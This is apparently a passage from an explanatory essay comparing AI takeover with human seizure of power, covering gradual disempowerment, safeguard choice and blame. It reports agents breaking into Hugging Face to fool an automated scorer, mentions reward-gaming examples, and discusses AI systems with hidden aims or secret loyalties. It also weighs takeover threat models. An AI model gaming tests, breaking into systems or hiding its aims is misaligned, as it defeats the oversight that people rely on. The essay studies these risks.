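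A higher risk of extinction doesn't by itself make an AI takeover worse than a human one. Nobody has measured the quantities involved, but suppose an AI takeover has a 40 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise leaves a future worth 60 percent of what it could have been. Suppose a human takeover has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise leaves a future worth 20 percent. On average, the AI takeover then keeps 0.6 × 60 = 36 percent of the value, and the human takeover keeps 0.95 × 20 = 19 percent. If the future under the human ruler were worth 50 percent instead, the human takeover would keep 47.5 percent and be better.

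The readers also questioned whether the good behaviour of today's models would last. One pointed to a network meant to identify tumours that learned to identify measuring rulers instead, much as the boat-racing program learned to collect targets. Davidson expects AI systems to care about things that people would recognise and mostly approve of, but he worries that future systems may do most of their training on automated tasks, which reward drives such as making steady progress and finishing on time. A system with these drives might devote the future to something worthless to people.

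The agents that broke into Hugging Face, mostly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, fit this worry better than they fit Davidson's description of early-2025 models as "really nice and ethical". But they were trying to pass a test, so their behavior is weak evidence of how such agents would treat people they ruled.

### Could people recover?

A catastrophe is worse if people can never undo it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss. *Domination* means that someone has illegitimate power over other people. A basketball coach who runs training with the team's consent and for its benefit has power over the players but doesn't dominate them. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over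 the decisions that shape civilisation.

The three can occur separately, as the table shows.

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human dictator starves and terrorises everyone else | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI system takes the land and energy people live on, but gives them no orders | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and leave people to run the Earth | No | No | Yes |

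The dictator doesn't disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because one human still decides how civilisation develops. That is little comfort to everyone else on Earth, who have no more say than they would under an AI system. Of the three kinds of loss, only disenfranchisement depends on whether the ruler is human. Bales leaves open how bad each one is.

People who live under a human dictator might still have a better chance of recovery. Dictators die, and they have always needed soldiers who could refuse to shoot and workers who could strike. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why advanced AI could remove these limits on a ruler's power. If machines did all the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. AI systems could also continue to carry out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, and a single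 world government would have no foreign enemies to fear.

Suppose a regime that needs human soldiers and workers has a 20 percent chance of falling in any decade, while one that needs nobody has a 1 percent chance. After fifty years, the first has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent chance of still being in power, and the second 0.99⁵ ≈ 95 percent. Knowing whether the regime still needs people therefore helps more in predicting recovery than knowing whether a person gives the orders. But after extinction, nobody would be left to recover. A reader in the LessWrong discussion used this point to argue for human rule, because even a terrible society can change while its people are alive.

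Bales doubts that the most extreme losses are likely. An AI system would have a reason to dominate people only if it was strong enough to overpower them but still had something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. Even then, it might get what it wanted more easily by trading with them. It could also harm people without wanting power over them, by taking the resources they need, but this is likely only if it has goals so large that no amount of resources is enough. Bales considers the arguments that AI systems will have such goals and abilities speculative.

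### Losing control without a takeover

Davidson and Bales both ask what happens if someone seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control even if nobody seizes power. On their account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, states would have less reason to satisfy their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states with those that live on oil revenue, which can ignore people they don't need to tax.

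This outcome could happen even if nobody wants it and each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A company might hand decisions to AI systems because its competitors do, and a government might do the same to keep up with rival countries. Politicians could still win elections and pass laws while they and their ministries, like the signing ruler, rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

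Attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. Suppose AI systems take most jobs and the government shares out the profits. People can then buy food, but the government gains power over them because they depend on its payments and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think such effects could reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

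Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, replies that this account includes the feedback that makes the drift worse but leaves out the feedback that could slow it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank then fails. Similarly, the expectation of losing control to AI could provoke protests, new laws or serious conflict before any loss occurs, and the drift could then branch or reverse.

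This is a good reason to doubt that the drift must continue to its end, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies that gain from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Resistance would probably be easier while employers and governments still need people, so it would help to notice the drift early. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how complicated legislation has become. These measures would complement RAND's counts of the humans in decisive coalitions.

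If people lost control in this way, blaming either a human ruler or an AI system for seizing power would be misleading. Asking who took control would also suggest the wrong remedy, because removing any one politician, company or AI system would leave the incentives in place.

### Which safeguard to choose

Human and AI seizures of power share some causes. 80,000 Hours notes that humans or AI systems could exploit a large AI workforce to take power without having to persuade thousands of people to help. An AI system might also be secretly loyal to its maker or secretly pursue its own aims, and either would be hard to detect from outside. Audits for hidden aims therefore help against both dangers, as does security that stops people or AI systems from tampering with how a company trains its models.

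Other measures reduce one danger but increase another. An AI developer with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, which might make an AI takeover less likely, but whoever ran it would have enormous power. Government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so.

Suppose the signing ruler's country can adopt only one safeguard against the decrees, and the whole loss counts as 100. Parliament could gain the power to remove the ruler at once, which would prevent the entire loss if she is in control but none of it if the system is. Parliament could instead gain the power to replace the system, which would prevent the entire loss if the system is in control but none of it if she is. Or independent judges could review every arrest, which would prevent 60 percent of the loss in either case. The table assumes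 that the ruler and the system are equally likely to be in control.

| Safeguard | Loss prevented if the ruler is in control | Loss prevented if the system is in control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the ruler | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Replacing the system | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Reviewing every arrest | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Whichever works best, if parliament knew who was in control | 100 | 100 | 100 |

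Without further evidence, parliament should choose the judges, who would prevent 60 points of the loss. Knowing for certain who is in control would be worth another 40 points, because parliament could then choose the safeguard that prevents the whole loss. Acting on a test that identified the right party 80 percent of the time would prevent 80 points on average, a gain of 20, while a test that was right only 60 percent of the time would add nothing. Even a certain answer would come too late if more than 40 percent of the loss happened during the investigation, because parliament would have done better to appoint the judges at the start.

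If the country had the resources for both specialised safeguards, it could remove the ruler and replace the system without needing to know who was in control. Knowing would only let it skip the unnecessary safeguard.

The 40 points also depend on there being a fact to know. If nothing determines whether the ruler or the system is in control, no investigation can find out. But parliament only needs to know what would happen if it removed the ruler or replaced the system, and that can have an answer even when the question about control doesn't. If the decrees depend on both her fear and the system's drafts, either specialised safeguard would prevent the whole loss. If she and the system would each have produced the same decrees alone, neither safeguard would help by itself. Suppose these two cases and the two in the table are equally likely. Each specialised safeguard still prevents 50 points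 on average and the judges 60. Knowing which of the four cases holds would let parliament prevent (100 + 100 + 100 + 60)/4 = 90, so the knowledge would be worth 30 points instead of 40.

This also helps with the case in which the ruler and the system have shaped each other for ten years. Replacing the system ten years ago might have prevented her fear of unrest, but replacing it now might not help, because she is already afraid. Someone choosing a safeguard for her country can only make changes that are still possible, so they have reason to ask what replacing the system tomorrow would do, instead of what replacing it ten years ago would have done. Someone designing safeguards for another country that has just bought such a system has reason to ask about the whole ten years.

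### Who is to blame?

Whether the ruler or the system was in control usually still matters after a catastrophe has happened, because the catastrophe is rarely over when people start to argue about it. If citizens overthrow the ruler and leave the system in place, her successor may soon be signing similar decrees. Some people would still call attribution a distraction. An inquiry into whether the ruler or the system imprisoned people won't free them any sooner, and arguments about blame take time and attention from changes that would help in either case, such as judicial reform. This objection is most convincing when the answer would only identify the culprit.

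The opposing view is that ignoring who was in control gives everyone involved an excuse. The ruler can claim that the system misled her, and the firm can claim that she signed every decree. This argument is about incentives, so it doesn't depend on rulers already making such claims. Suppose a ruler values the power she would gain from an oppressive decree at 10, and would lose 40 if a court convicted her. If she expects a 40 percent chance of conviction, her expected loss is 16, which is more than she would gain by signing. If blaming the system would halve that chance, her expected loss falls to 8, and signing becomes worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding how much to spend on testing.

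A law could remove both excuses without settling who was in control, by making the ruler and the firm each liable for all of the harm. This would encourage both to be careful, but it could also turn someone who had no way to prevent the harm into a moral crumple zone. A court would therefore still have to ask what each person knew and could have done, which is easier to establish than who was in control. Still, if nobody met the conditions for blame, there would be a responsibility gap, however bad the harm was.

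Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case for blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. If thousands of companies replaced their staff with AI systems, each could truthfully say that its own choice made no difference to the outcome. They could still deserve blame for what they did together, for instance if they lobbied against rules that would have bound them all equally. A company that asked for such rules, and automated only after failing to get them, would have a much better defence.
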